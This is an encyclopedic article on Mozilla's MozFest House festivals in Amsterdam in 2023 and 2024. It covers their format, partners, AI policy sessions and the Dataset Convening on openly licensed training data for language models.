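# MozFest House Amsterdam, 2023 and 2024

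## How MozFest House worked and how it differed from the large festivals

MozFest House Amsterdam was a small festival on technology and society that the Mozilla Foundation held in June 2023 and June 2024. The foundation, the American nonprofit behind the Firefox web browser, also campaigns, makes grants and does research on how the internet affects people. Its largest public event is the Mozilla Festival, or MozFest, a yearly gathering of activists, programmers, teachers, artists, journalists and policy specialists that began in Barcelona in 2010. A "House" is a smaller, regional version of that festival. Both Amsterdam editions took place at the Tolhuistuin, a cultural centre with a large garden on the north side of the IJ river, a few minutes by ferry from the central station.

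Both were about what Mozilla calls trustworthy AI. In its outline of the themes for 2023, the Mozilla Foundation described this as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and set out four issues. It attributed bias to systems whose design lets power be distributed unevenly, so the remedy is to redesign them. Transparency means being able to see the root of a problem. Data stewardship concerns who gathers and governs personal data, and why the people it describes get so little of its value. Movement building concerns people rather than software, specifically trust and alliances between campaigning groups. None of the four comes with a test that an AI system could pass or fail. Trustworthy AI in this sense is closer to an agenda for a community than to a technical standard, which helps explain how a programme on it could cover methane emissions, gig work and arguments in the family group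 chat.

### From London to the House

The first MozFest was about as big as the first Amsterdam House. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest Is Moving To Amsterdam March 2021*, 300 people put the programme together in a hotel lobby in the morning, then met in tents on a square in Barcelona. The festival moved to London in 2011 and grew. *MozFest* (2018), a notice from the Harvard research group metaLAB, puts attendance in 2017 at 2,500 people from 50 countries. According to the Library Innovation Lab's *MozFest 2018* (2018), the next year's festival weekend filled all nine floors of Ravensbourne University, with a separate "space" for each of six subjects, such as privacy or web literacy. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, reported more than 300 sessions that year.

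MozFest House began as an addition to the main festival. In 2017 Mozilla took over a single venue in central London for the week before the festival weekend, so that partners such as the BBC's research department and the civic technology group BetaNYC could run events for their own audiences. By the last London festival, in 2019, the House had nearly 50 events, including a life-science hackathon and a training on AI for young people, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest 2019 Highlights*. The name later came to mean a free-standing festival in a particular region.

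Mozilla left London because the city was expensive and visas for its guests were harder to get each year. It planned to spend three years in Amsterdam from March 2021, partly because of the city's public commitments on privacy and data transparency. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest 2021* (2020), the festival's director, Sarah Allen, moved the whole programme online because of the pandemic and redirected the money for travel stipends to things such as training, cameras and wifi boosters. The plan still included a "taster" weekend in Amsterdam if health rules allowed. I amsterdam's *MozFest 2021* (2021), from the city's promotion office, calls the online festival the most successful edition ever and reports that the city advertised it on more than 250 street displays.

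The main festival stayed online in 2022 and 2023. The Mozilla Foundation (2022) explained that some countries still restricted travel and that an online event let everybody take part. In the same notice, it promised a MozFest House in Amsterdam to honour the city as host. The event would be for local people, and local partners would help to design it around local issues. The team confirmed the June date when the online festival closed in March 2023 (Mozilla Foundation, *Wrapping Up MozFest 2023*, 2023). That festival ran for five days with 6,000 announced participants, according to Information Today's *And Now for Something Completely Different* (2023).

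The Mozilla Foundation's recap of MozFest House 2023 reported just over 300 people, about a tenth of the attendance at the last London festival. Its 2024 recap gave the number of sessions and facilitators but not attendance.

| Edition | Form | Length | Participants | Sessions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, October 2019 | In person, two venues | 7 days | 3,000 | No total; over 300 the year before | Mozilla Foundation; APC |
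| March 2021 | Online | 12 days | Over 9,500 | Almost 600 | I amsterdam |
| March 2023 | Online | 5 days | 6,000 | Over 400 | Information Today |
| Amsterdam, June 2023 | In person, one venue | 2.5 days | Over 300 | 84 activities | Mozilla Foundation |
| Amsterdam, June 2024 | In person, one venue | 2 days and an opening afternoon | No figure | Over 90 | Mozilla Foundation |

The online totals need care because a person who joined one session from home may count the same as someone who spent a week in London. Even if those totals are discounted heavily, the House was a small event by Mozilla's standards.

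In 2023, MozFest House was a side event to the online festival, and the Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest House is coming to Amsterdam June 20-21* anticipated another virtual MozFest in 2024. MozillaWiki's *Mozilla Festival* instead lists the 2024 House as that year's festival and includes no virtual edition. The Mozilla Festival (2024) plan consisted of two Houses, in Amsterdam and Zambia, plus monthly online gatherings. It was based on the idea that people could present their work on a regional platform, among their own communities, and that local initiatives could bring about global change.

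### How an edition came together

MozillaWiki's *Mozilla Festival/MozFest 2023* describes MozFest as an "unconference" in design, where attendees supply most of the programme and organisers prefer interactive sessions. At the large festivals the work started with the wranglers, mostly volunteers from the community, who chose the themes. For the online festival of March 2023, they met at a retreat in Amsterdam the previous October and settled on eight spaces, with names such as "Humans Behind the Machine", according to MozillaWiki's *Mozfest/2023*. An open call for sessions followed, which for the 2021 festival ran for four weeks and closed more than three months before the opening. Wranglers then selected and shaped the proposals, facilitators led the sessions, and volunteers kept the place running. On its website, the Mozilla Festival team compares this to giving the wranglers driving lessons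 and then handing them the car keys. When a facilitator failed to appear at one London session in 2019, the 30 or 40 people waiting ran it themselves.

Getting onto the programme of the first Amsterdam House took fewer steps. Mozilla invited local partners and asked any local person or group with a project on bias, transparency or data stewardship to email an idea. By 2024 the House had more of the festival's usual organisation, and in its recap Mozilla credits over 20 wranglers and more than 190 facilitators. Some entries in the published programme also appear to come from written applications. One refers to itself as "this proposal". In another, two facilitators in Eindhoven ask for a 90-minute slot and 20 to 25 participants, and the organisers gave them an hour.

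Visitors in 2023 registered at a garden party on the evening of Monday 19 June, then had two days of parallel sessions. Seats in the sessions were first come, first served, and those who missed out had installations, common rooms for working and free coffee. Everyone could meet at the main stage for the Dialogues and Debates, a series of keynotes and panels that opened with the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. During the same week, Mozilla ran and recorded online "fringe" events on generative AI policy, sustainable technology and how the decay of social media was affecting nonprofit groups. These let people who could not travel take some part in an otherwise in-person event.

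Sources give different dates for the first House because some leave out the opening evening. The foss.events calendar entry *MozFest House* (2023) lists 19 to 21 June, while Mozilla's wiki and the title of Mozilla's announcement list 20 and 21 June.

The session counts are harder to reconcile. Mozilla's recap reports 84 activities. The Mozilla Foundation's *Amsterdam covenant signed at MozFest to protect young people online* (2023), a press release from the following week, reports "more than 50 sessions", and Mozilla repeated that lower figure a year later. Both may be correct, because the 84 includes exhibitions, installations, podcasts, interviews and performances as well as workshops and round tables. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the number of talks and workshops.

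In 2023 Mozilla sold full passes and day tickets, with the Monday welcome as an extra for day visitors. The 2024 prices, from the Mozilla Festival website, came in three tiers, all with access to the full programme:

- a community pass at €55, which Mozilla and the buyers of institutional passes subsidised
- a festival pass at €150 for early buyers, a saving of €50
- an institutional pass from €250 upward, at whatever price the buyer chose, with an invitation to a reception for funders and Mozilla executives

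The online festival in March 2023 let people pay what they could, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *What's Happening at MozFest 2023* (2023). MozFest House was harder to afford, with a fixed minimum of €55 plus travel, though this was still cheap for a conference of this kind.

### The 2024 schedule

Mozilla's published timetable, *MozFest House Amsterdam*, has 80 entries over three days, with three on Tuesday 11 June, 40 on Wednesday and 37 on Thursday. The total includes a picnic, a breathing class and the cutting of a birthday cake for Firefox.

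| Track | Entries | Discussions | Workshops | Plenaries, social events and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 18 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Allies and Partners | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Fair and Inclusive AI | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Our Democratic Futures | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Building Unified Futures | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Planetary Justice | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 38 | 24 | 18 |

Mozilla or its partners held all 11 plenaries, while 20 of the 24 workshops came from the four thematic tracks, which left most of the hands-on work to the community. The session labels are only a rough guide, since at least one "workshop" is a panel according to its own description, and one "discussion" is described as a participatory workshop.

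Tuesday was the arrival day. Yan, one of the festival's organisers, took a group around a data centre at the Amsterdam Science Park, a trip with a long waiting list, and the opening party began in the garden at 17:00. On the two full days, Wednesday and Thursday, hour-long sessions ran side by side in seven lettered rooms, including a tent and a garden house, and in the Ethical Dilemma Café, which was also an exhibit. Only the main stage had a programme at 11:00 and 14:30, so nobody had to choose between a keynote and a workshop. At noon on Wednesday, visitors could choose from eight sessions. Among other things, they could hear about AI in Dutch regional newsrooms or the rights of platform workers, design technology on ecological principles, brainstorm about the web with Mozilla staff, or try out a prototype guide to monitoring social media. Thursday closed with a showcase of projects that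 Mozilla funds, a 15-minute closing circle and a concert.

The regional focus of MozFest House shows more clearly in its choice of partners than in its audience. Several sessions were closely tied to Amsterdam. City officials asked visitors to help shape the city's policy on AI, and the founder of a debt-help charity in Amsterdam South East talked about poverty in a digital world. The panel on election disinformation offered live captions in Dutch, but the working language was English. The same programme had sessions on games in African languages, indigenous knowledge in Indonesia and a South African service for reporting disinformation. Mozilla had intended the House for local communities, but its recaps describe people from across Europe in 2023 and from "different parts of the world" in 2024.

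The 80 entries do not match Mozilla's other figures for 2024 either. In May the Mozilla Foundation (2024) advertised "more than 30 interactive sessions", and after the event it counted over 90 sessions, workshops and art experiences. The art probably accounts for most of the difference between the 80 entries and the later count. Only one installation is listed separately in the timetable, while the recap describes about ten more. The public programme also omits the Dataset Convening, an invitation-only workshop on open training data held with the research group EleutherAI on 11 June.

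No attendance figure is available for 2024, so the number of facilitators is the best clue to the festival's size that year. If about as many people came as in 2023, well over half of them led or spoke in a session. That would suit a festival meant for participants rather than spectators, but it would also mean that many sessions had small audiences made up largely of other facilitators.

### The partners

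In its recap and press release for 2023, Mozilla mentioned organisations mainly by what they did. For 2024, it gave two different lists. In the May press release, it named the City of Amsterdam, Digital Rights House, Waag and DROG Group as local partners and described joint work with EleutherAI and the Pulitzer Center. In the recap, it thanked four partners, the city, the Pulitzer Center, Waag and the Royal Shakespeare Company. The table includes suppliers and co-hosts as well as formal partners.

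| Year | Organisation | Part in the festival |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Municipality of Amsterdam, the school group ZAAM, Samen voor Jongeren Amsterdam | Signed a covenant on young people's safety online |
| 2023 | Digital Rights House | Signed the covenant; presented a study of the Dutch register of government algorithms |
| 2023 | European Center for Not-for-Profit Law | Led a session with Mozilla on the EU's Digital Services Act |
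| 2023 | Thomson Reuters Foundation, Access Now | Hosted a session on free legal help for digital rights activists |
| 2023 | Creative Commons | Consulted participants on generative AI and sharing |
| 2024 | City of Amsterdam | Held a public dialogue on its vision for AI |
| 2024 | Digital Rights House | Led the conversation on digital poverty |
| 2024 | Waag, DROG Group | Collaborated as local partners; Mozilla did not spell out their roles |
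| 2024 | Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism | Ran three sessions on reporting about AI |
| 2024 | EleutherAI | Convened the dataset workshop with Mozilla |
| 2024 | Royal Shakespeare Company | Gave a performance and talk on the main stage |
| 2024 | STRAAT Museum | Collaborated with Firefox on a mural |
| 2024 | Together & Dedicated | Co-produced the closing concert |
| 2024 | Bee Agency | Handled local production, press and video |
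| 2024 | InkDot | Worked on support materials for facilitators |

### After Amsterdam

Mozilla took the format to Africa after each Amsterdam edition. At the end of the 2023 House, it announced one in Kenya, held on 21 and 22 September, which focused on eastern and southern Africa. Funders and policymakers attended as well as activists and builders. After the 2024 House, Mozilla planned a two-day event in Lusaka, Zambia, for November. Community tickets were to be free, whereas Amsterdam had charged €55.

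In 2025 Mozilla went back to a single festival, in Barcelona, where MozFest had started. It ran there on 7 to 9 November 2025 and again on 28 to 30 October 2026, the second time at Fabra i Coats, a former textile factory. The 2026 theme was "Wilding", and the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Festival 2026* lists 109 sessions, in tracks ranging from nature and youth to software developers and company founders. In *What I learned at MozFest 2026*, Belshaw (2026), who attended, rates the venue far above the previous year's and says the conversations between sessions were the best part of the festival. With 109 sessions over three days, the 2026 festival was much closer in scale to the Amsterdam Houses than to the week in London or the 12 days online.

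Mozilla said it left London because of cost and visas, went online because of the pandemic, and started the Houses for local work. It does not seem to have published a reason for giving up the regional format.

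## AI policy and accountability in the talks and workshops

Most policy sessions at the two Amsterdam festivals were about holding companies and governments accountable for technology already in use. Mozilla's recaps give a sentence or two on each main-stage event, and for many workshops the only record is the description their facilitators wrote beforehand. These sources identify the speakers and subjects more clearly than the arguments.

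### Haugen's keynote

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal company documents to the press and US regulators in 2021. In Amsterdam she seems to have talked more about social change than about Facebook. According to the Mozilla Foundation's recap, she went through historical examples and argued that collective change begins with individuals. In a remark quoted in the foundation's press release, she said people often think they are on their own, "but by finding just one ally you can change that." She urged the audience to act together to hold large technology companies accountable, especially over AI.

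J. Bob Alotta, the Mozilla executive who introduced Haugen, had instead stressed people's collective power. The two views are compatible if an individual's first job is to find allies, which is probably what Haugen meant. Afterwards, she discussed journalism, democracy and social media moderation with Mark Surman, the foundation's president. MozFest's *Highlights* lists these three topics but not the positions either of them took.

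### The covenant on young people online

During the festival, Alexander Scholtes, the Amsterdam alderman for digital affairs, signed a covenant titled "Digital Awareness Online Living Environment" with the school group ZAAM, Digital Rights House and the youth organisation Samen voor Jongeren Amsterdam. They committed to teaching young people about online safety. The Mozilla Foundation's press release mentions only one concrete measure, more lessons on digital safety in schools, and gives no number of lessons, deadline or budget. No technology company signed, and the covenant, as Mozilla described it, placed no obligations on the platforms that Haugen had criticised.

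The city kept working on the subject and later supported Samen voor Jongeren Amsterdam in developing an Online Youth Monitor, according to *Young netizens programme*, a page on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. The programme also includes a project that collects young people's ideas for making platforms safer and more pleasant. In July 2025 a council committee dealt with an action plan on young people's online lives for 2025 and 2026. The summary in openresearch.amsterdam's *General Affairs Committee July 3, 2025* (2025) goes well beyond school lessons, calling for "fundamental societal change" and an online environment that supports young people's well-being. This work continues the covenant's subject and one of its partnerships, but the city might have done the same without the covenant.

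Digital Rights House also presented a study at the 2023 festival on how citizens could be more involved in the Algorithm Register. The Dutch House of Representatives had called for the register, an inventory of high-risk government algorithms. It had opened the year before, and experts were already complaining of poor implementation and incomplete entries.

### Platforms and the law in 2023

Deceptive designs, or dark patterns, are interfaces that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Mozilla Foundation's example is a subscription that is easy to start and seems impossible to cancel. On the 2023 main stage, Dries Cuijpers, a lawyer in the consumer division of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets, discussed examples and the relevant law with Constanța Roșca, a doctoral researcher at Maastricht University. Cuijpers was the only named speaker on that stage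 whose employer could fine companies. Kush Amlani, who works on competition and regulation at Mozilla, moderated the discussion.

Mozilla and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, led a workshop on putting the Digital Services Act into practice. The Act is the EU law on how online platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The workshop took place two months before the duties for the largest platforms took effect. The Act also bans deceptive design, so the workshop partly overlapped with the panel. Mozilla's recap gives the workshop's topic but no conclusions.

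On its festival site, Mozilla posed two questions for the panel on race, class and fame: whether exploitation had spread from offline to online life, and what people lose in pursuing fame. The speakers discussed how the influencer economy preserves existing power structures, and how racial and class divides grow when most big technology companies are American. Seyi Akiwowo described the abuse she had received online. When asked what gave him hope, the journalist Symeon Brown pointed to meeting people offline, as at MozFest.

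AI was more prominent in the smaller sessions. In its preview, the Mozilla Foundation described a session that used physical objects to show how power dynamics shape the way an AI system is made, so that people with no technical experience could take part. In another, visitors designed an algorithm and then checked whether it accidentally disadvantaged some of their peers. A round table on feminist approaches to AI policy covered the whole production chain, starting with the extraction of raw materials.

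### The main stage in 2024

Mona Chalabi, a data journalist and illustrator with a Pulitzer Prize, gave the 2024 keynote. According to the Mozilla Foundation's recap, she argued that statistics can make social and economic injustice visible, but only if somebody turns them into information people can relate to, and she told the audience to be critical of what mainstream media present. She draws data in bold colours, on subjects such as police violence and the cost of dying. The drawings are also meant to make viewers think about what nobody can know from the data, according to MozFest's *Mona Chalabi*. Mozilla billed the keynote as a talk on journalism and algorithmic ethics, though the argument in the recap would apply to any statistics.

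The panel on election disinformation met three days after the European Parliament elections. Its speakers included Rachel Carmona, who ran the Women's March, and Ruurd Oosterwoud of the local partner DROG Group. The recap highlights their emphasis on using online platforms to share accurate information. Judging by its description in Mozilla's timetable, a workshop the next day made a fuller version of this argument. The facilitators wrote that disinformation works by separating groups of people from a society's shared stories and values. They argued that governments and platforms can try to keep hostile content out, but somebody also has to rebuild the shared stories, which requires campaigners to reach people outside their own circle.

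The diagnosis is reasonable, but the remedy depends on people paying attention. An attendee from the design research firm Stby noted in the firm's *Our MozFest 2024 Takeaways* (2024) that nuanced stories take time and effort to understand, and asked how to motivate people to make that effort.

A panel on AI in war featured Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now, Chatham House fellow Olga Tokariuk, human rights activist Kambale Musavuli, and Hanan Elmasu. The planned topics ranged from autonomous weapons to algorithms that support military decisions. According to the Mozilla Foundation's recap, the panel called for transparency and accountability when armies use AI in conflicts, and drew attention to exploitation in the production of technology. The second point extends responsibility beyond those who use a system to the people and companies that supply its parts. The recap does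 not include a proposal for who should enforce any of this.

The ecology panel, with the designer Eric Klarenbeek, Andrea Ixchíu and Kersti Wissenbach, discussed the environmental harm from data centres, telecommunications networks and cloud computing. The panellists urged methods that work in harmony with nature. Another attendee from Stby wrote that data centres save and reuse energy because it is cheaper, but still need enormous amounts of it. Some in the Netherlands run on wind power from turbines in rural communities that often neither want them nor benefit from them. Switching to renewable electricity therefore cuts emissions but may not resolve the dispute over land and fairness.

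Mozilla brought together the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, Itika Sharma of the news site Rest of World, and Solana Larsen, who edits Mozilla's podcast, for the panel on journalism about AI. The panel's premise, set out in MozFest's *Dialogues & Debates* (2024), was that technology news focuses on those who hold power over AI. The speakers wanted more reporting on people at the margins, including those who find ways around the dominant companies.

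### Organising around the AI Act

The EU had just adopted its AI Act when the 2024 festival opened. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and sets requirements for others. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, Karolina Iwańska of ECNL, Sarah Chander and Liva Vikmane called their workshop "We're not done yet". They planned to map the implementation timetable with participants and find where civil society could still influence the process. Organisations would then say what they intended to work on and what they needed, so that advocates, technologists and researchers could support one another.

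The workshop started from the premise that a law like this leaves much to be settled after the vote. One Stby attendee drew the same lesson from the festival. She expected years of clarification and negotiation, in which industry, campaigners and the press would have to stay involved to keep the law's original intent from being weakened. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages. Bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

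Two other sessions started from doubts about this kind of regulation. "Think Globally, Regulate Locally" treated the concentration of data, money and computing power as the underlying problem and considered antitrust law and industrial policy as remedies. In the other, the campaign group Defend Democracy and the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak argued that democracies should govern how platforms are designed rather than regulate their content afterwards.

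### ECNL, Discord and AI moderation

The session with the best-documented follow-up was a consultation for Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. ECNL and Society Inside had written a "Framework for Meaningful Engagement", a method for involving outsiders in the development of AI, after consulting nearly 300 people. It has three parts: the company and the people it consults agree on a shared purpose, the process earns their trust, and their input visibly changes the product. ECNL (2023) announced a pilot to test the method on Discord's use of large language models to flag content that endangers children, educate users and moderate conversations.

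The consultations began in Amsterdam on 13 June 2024, with technical experts in digital rights. Later rounds took place in Lisbon, at Discord's head office in San Francisco, online with young people, and in Taipei in February 2025. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes how the subject had by then shifted to models that detect abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. Two foundations paid for ECNL's work. Discord paid for participants' travel, the venues and catering, and compensated those who took part online.

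In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, Discord reports hearing that aggressive banter may be how a team of players bonds, while a model that does not know the context can miss quiet harassment. Teenagers' slang changes weekly, and sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a message. A model trained mostly on widely used languages may misjudge speakers of other languages. Developers of a moderation system therefore need to keep updating its training data and to test for false alarms before they release it.

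The effects of the consultation are harder to establish, and it is still unclear whether the pilot met the framework's third test, visible impact. Discord wrote that it was "actively reviewing" the findings to see how they could inform its design process, but did not name a feature that it had changed. ECNL acknowledged that it could recommend but not decide, and that it depended on the company for resources. It also found that participants have more influence when they are consulted before a product exists, but less to react to. ECNL, which never meant the pilot as an audit, was still satisfied with the partnership and planned to revise its framework and watch what Discord did next.

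ECNL continued with the subject in 2025, publishing a report on the human rights effects of language models in content moderation. Its main author, Marlena Wisniak, discussed the report with Hendrix (2025) in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*. ECNL also used the pilot as a case study at that year's Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting.

### Amsterdam's vision for AI

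City officials were still developing their AI policy when they came to the 2024 festival. They had already held dialogues with residents in every district, with primary schools and with experts, and they asked festival visitors what AI meant for life in the city. The city published the policy in November 2024, according to The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025).

The City of Amsterdam's *Amsterdamse Visie op AI* (2024) sets out principles that go beyond existing legal requirements: AI should put people first, be reliable, and be sustainable and fit for the future. It also describes dilemmas. AI could plan freight traffic to cut emissions, but training and running the model also uses energy. Decisions based on city data might suit the average Amsterdammer but fail the "birds of paradise", unusual people who are not represented in the model.

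In all the dialogues, residents felt that something is lost when technology takes over people's tasks. They found AI convincing only where experts work alongside it and judge whether it is desirable, whether its output is reliable and whether the benefits justify the costs. One participant from Amsterdam South East compared using AI without experts to letting puppies play with hyenas.

The vision identifies the residents it quotes by district, so the festival's own contribution is hard to trace. It also leaves concrete measures to a later "AI Agenda", which the city was still drafting in August 2025, according to The GovLab. *A human-centred promise, a structural blind spot*, a critique in the local paper Amsterdam Alternative, notes the vision's cautious tone and its preference for the term "intensive automation", but calls for a rethink based on the commons, meaning resources that a community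 owns and runs together.

### Investigating algorithms and supply chains

The Pulitzer Center brought journalists from its AI Accountability Fellowship, which funds reporting on the effects of AI. Their three sessions followed an AI system from its data to its effects.

- "Investigating the Black Box", with Pablo Jiménez Arandia, Karol Ilagan and Federico Acosta Rainis, asked how a reporter can find out how an algorithm works, and how to improve the methods for doing so.
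- "Data and Diversity in AI", with Boyoung Lim, Joanna Kao, Naipanoi Lepapa and Srishti Jaswal, was about whom the collection of data harms or leaves out, and how it affects elections.
- "Following the AI Supply Chain", with Lim, Niamh McIntyre and Tatiana Dias, traced two kinds of business across borders.

MozFest's *Following the AI Supply Chain* (2024) covers the trade in surveillance technology and the intermediaries that hand out small tasks to the gig workers who train AI. Supply chains give journalists a practical way to investigate AI, because a company can keep its model secret but reporters can still talk to its contractors and workers. Mozilla advertised the sessions to journalists from across the Netherlands as a chance to learn how to hold the makers of AI to account.

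### What "trustworthy AI" covered

At least nine of the 80 entries in the 2024 timetable dealt with elections and disinformation, more than any other policy subject. About six dealt with the environmental impact of computing. The table lists one session for each of the main subjects.

| Subject | Session in 2024 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Inclusive data for AI | The language-data company TAUS estimated that over 90% of the data behind popular language models is in English |
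| Labour | Digital workers, unite! | Low wages and weak protection for people who work through online platforms |
| Surveillance | Following the AI Supply Chain | How journalists trace the trade in surveillance technology |
| Elections | Democracy by Design | How platforms handled the European elections, and what to demand of them next |
| Energy use | Measuring the carbon footprint of software | A free tool that estimates emissions from the hardware, the running time and the source of the electricity |

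Very little of the programme dealt with the safety of advanced AI, meaning whether people can keep control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Two sessions came closest to the subject.

Siddhant Chatterjee and Emre Kazim led a session on auditing algorithms. They planned to ask why a company would make governance a business goal, and whether regulation alone can contain the risks of large generative models. They would then compare model evaluations, which test how a model behaves, with algorithm audits, which check a system against a set of requirements. The last part would cover using both to decide how to release a model responsibly. These questions are also central for people who worry about much more powerful systems, though the session description does not mention loss of control.

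The other, by Ahmed X. Medien and Guillén Torres, was a trial run of an "AI alignment assembly", a citizens' dialogue concerned mainly with democratic representation. Participants would give their hopes and fears about AI before and during the event, and their answers would guide legislators. In technical research, "alignment" instead means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The session's description uses "Artificial General Intelligence", a term for AI with broadly human-level abilities, for systems already used in places such as the courts.

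Mozilla justifies this emphasis by arguing that the present danger lies in who controls the technology. In a press release (Mozilla Foundation, 2024), Alotta spoke of "powerful AI and even more powerful tech companies" and called for joint action on fair policy, open source and trustworthy AI. A year earlier, the Mozilla Foundation had argued that AI already affects nearly every technology people use, so choices made now determine how much privacy, safety and fairness people will have. In the foreword to the city's vision, Scholtes goes further and rejects the idea that AI is an existential threat.

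Many prominent AI researchers disagree with Scholtes. Three weeks before the first Amsterdam House, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two sessions loosely related to this subject, out of 80, is very little for a programme on whether AI deserves trust, even though bias and working conditions are no less important and a festival of 300 people cannot cover everything. The gap looks larger in late 2026, because AI systems are far more capable than they were then.

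## Open training data: the Dataset Convening and the Creative Commons workshops

Several festival sessions touched on the data used to train AI, but the most detailed work took place in private. On 11 June 2024, the day of the opening party, Mozilla and EleutherAI held the Dataset Convening, a workshop on building collections of text that anyone may lawfully use for training. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, took part, and the next day it held two public sessions on how creators can say whether and on what terms AI developers may use their work.

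### Why developers stopped sharing their data

A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and much of it is copyrighted. Developers used to describe their sources, as Google did for its T5 model and Meta for the first LLaMA. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), the paper that came out of the convening, says that outsiders now know little about the data behind the most popular models, and names copyright lawsuits as one of several reasons. Mozilla also cites competitive pressure, and says that developers now hardly ever share or even describe the text they use for the main stage of training.

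Secrecy makes it harder for researchers to find out what a model has memorised or where its biases come from. It also favours large companies, which can live with legal uncertainty or pay hundreds of millions of dollars for exclusive content deals, while small firms, universities and public bodies depend on datasets that others have published.

EleutherAI, which promotes open-source AI, had tried to fill that gap in 2020 with the Pile, a 22-part dataset. Its GPT-Neo model followed in early 2021 and was the first LLM trained on data that its creators had made public, according to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*. But the Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books, which became a liability for the developers who used it, as Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* recounts. Copyright holders had the dataset removed from hosting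 sites. Several organisations told EleutherAI that legal or ethical concerns kept them from using the Pile, though they wanted to. EleutherAI therefore decided to build its successor, the Common Pile, entirely from public domain and openly licensed text.

### The convening on 11 June

Mozilla invited 30 people to the Dataset Convening, but its published list has 35 names because it includes some remote contributors. Nine worked for Mozilla or its AI company, and four for Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets. Others came from startups such as Pleias and Together AI, research institutes such as the Alan Turing Institute, and civil society groups such as Open Future and Ushahidi. The list doesn't include OpenAI, Google, Meta, or any publisher or writers' union, so any consensus was among people who already favoured open data.

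Participants started from three datasets. EleutherAI presented the unfinished Common Pile. Pleias, a French company, contributed Common Corpus, which then consisted mostly of works published before 1884, and YouTube-Commons, a set of transcripts from videos that uploaders had put under a Creative Commons licence. Both organisations wanted to show that enough open text exists. EleutherAI wanted a fixed dataset that researchers could use for years to compare models, while Pleias hoped a community would keep improving its data, as volunteers do with Wikipedia.

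Much of the discussion was about how hard it is to extract text from PDFs, check licences by hand and work out what is legal in different countries. Participants also asked whether people can withdraw consent after a dataset is released, and what makes a dataset fair as well as lawful.

In May 2024, the Mozilla Foundation had said that a limited release of "The Pile v2" and guidelines would come by the end of the year. On the day of the convening, EleutherAI released a technical briefing and invited the public to comment on the dataset, by then renamed Common Pile. The guidelines became the paper by Baack and colleagues, which Mozilla (2025) announced on 21 January 2025. The first full version of the Common Pile followed in June 2025.

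### Three tiers of openness

Developers use "open" for datasets that differ a great deal. Baack and colleagues sort them into three tiers, each of which adds a condition.

| Tier | What an outsider can do | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rebuild a substantially similar dataset from the published sources and steps | mC4 |
| 2 | Also download the dataset, with no assurance about the licences of the texts | The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb |
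| 3 | Also use, change and share the dataset and every item in it, for any purpose | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows why the second and third tiers are easy to confuse. The institute released it under ODC-By, an open licence for databases. The licence lets developers copy the institute's selection and arrangement of the texts, in which the institute may own rights. But if Dolma includes a blog post whose author has reserved all rights, a developer who copies the post still needs the blogger's consent or an exception in copyright law, such as the one the EU allows for text and data mining. Many people nonetheless believe that Dolma is openly licensed. The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* lists Dolma, the Pile and C4 as "proprietary".

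Even a dataset's place in the top tier can be disputed. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) left YouTube-Commons out of their dataset because of the risk of "license laundering", in which somebody reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant. Instead, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos themselves. They also criticise Common Corpus for using OpenAlex, a research catalogue with inaccurate licence information, and for not keeping the licence of every document. Several of them had attended the convening, and within a year the builders of one case study had rejected the other two as not strict enough.

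### Principles and practices

The paper proposes seven principles:

1. Foster competition among LLM developers.
2. Make datasets reproducible, so that outsiders can hold their makers accountable.
3. Minimise harm and enable preference signals.
4. Support diversity, especially of languages.
5. Strive for reciprocity with the people who supply the data.
6. Work with like-minded groups, such as libraries and Wikipedia.
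7. Preserve data for the long term.

Few people at the convening would have objected to any of these. The recommended practices are more specific.

Builders should keep the web address and licence of each text through every stage of processing, in a standard format. Without this metadata, nobody can later find the texts that an author wants removed. When collecting data, builders should record how they established permission, and avoid sensitive details such as phone numbers and health information. They should not rely heavily on machine translation to add languages, because the results are often poor and miss cultural context. They should also give something back, as the Common Pile team did when it sent its transcripts to the YouTube channels whose videos it had used.

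When processing data, builders should explain what they mean by "high quality" and publish their filtering code. A crude list of banned words can remove medical articles about anatomy along with the abusive text it was meant to catch. When releasing a dataset, builders should offer a way to request removal, help people without technical training check whether their data is included, and use version control. They should not put new restrictions on works in the public domain.

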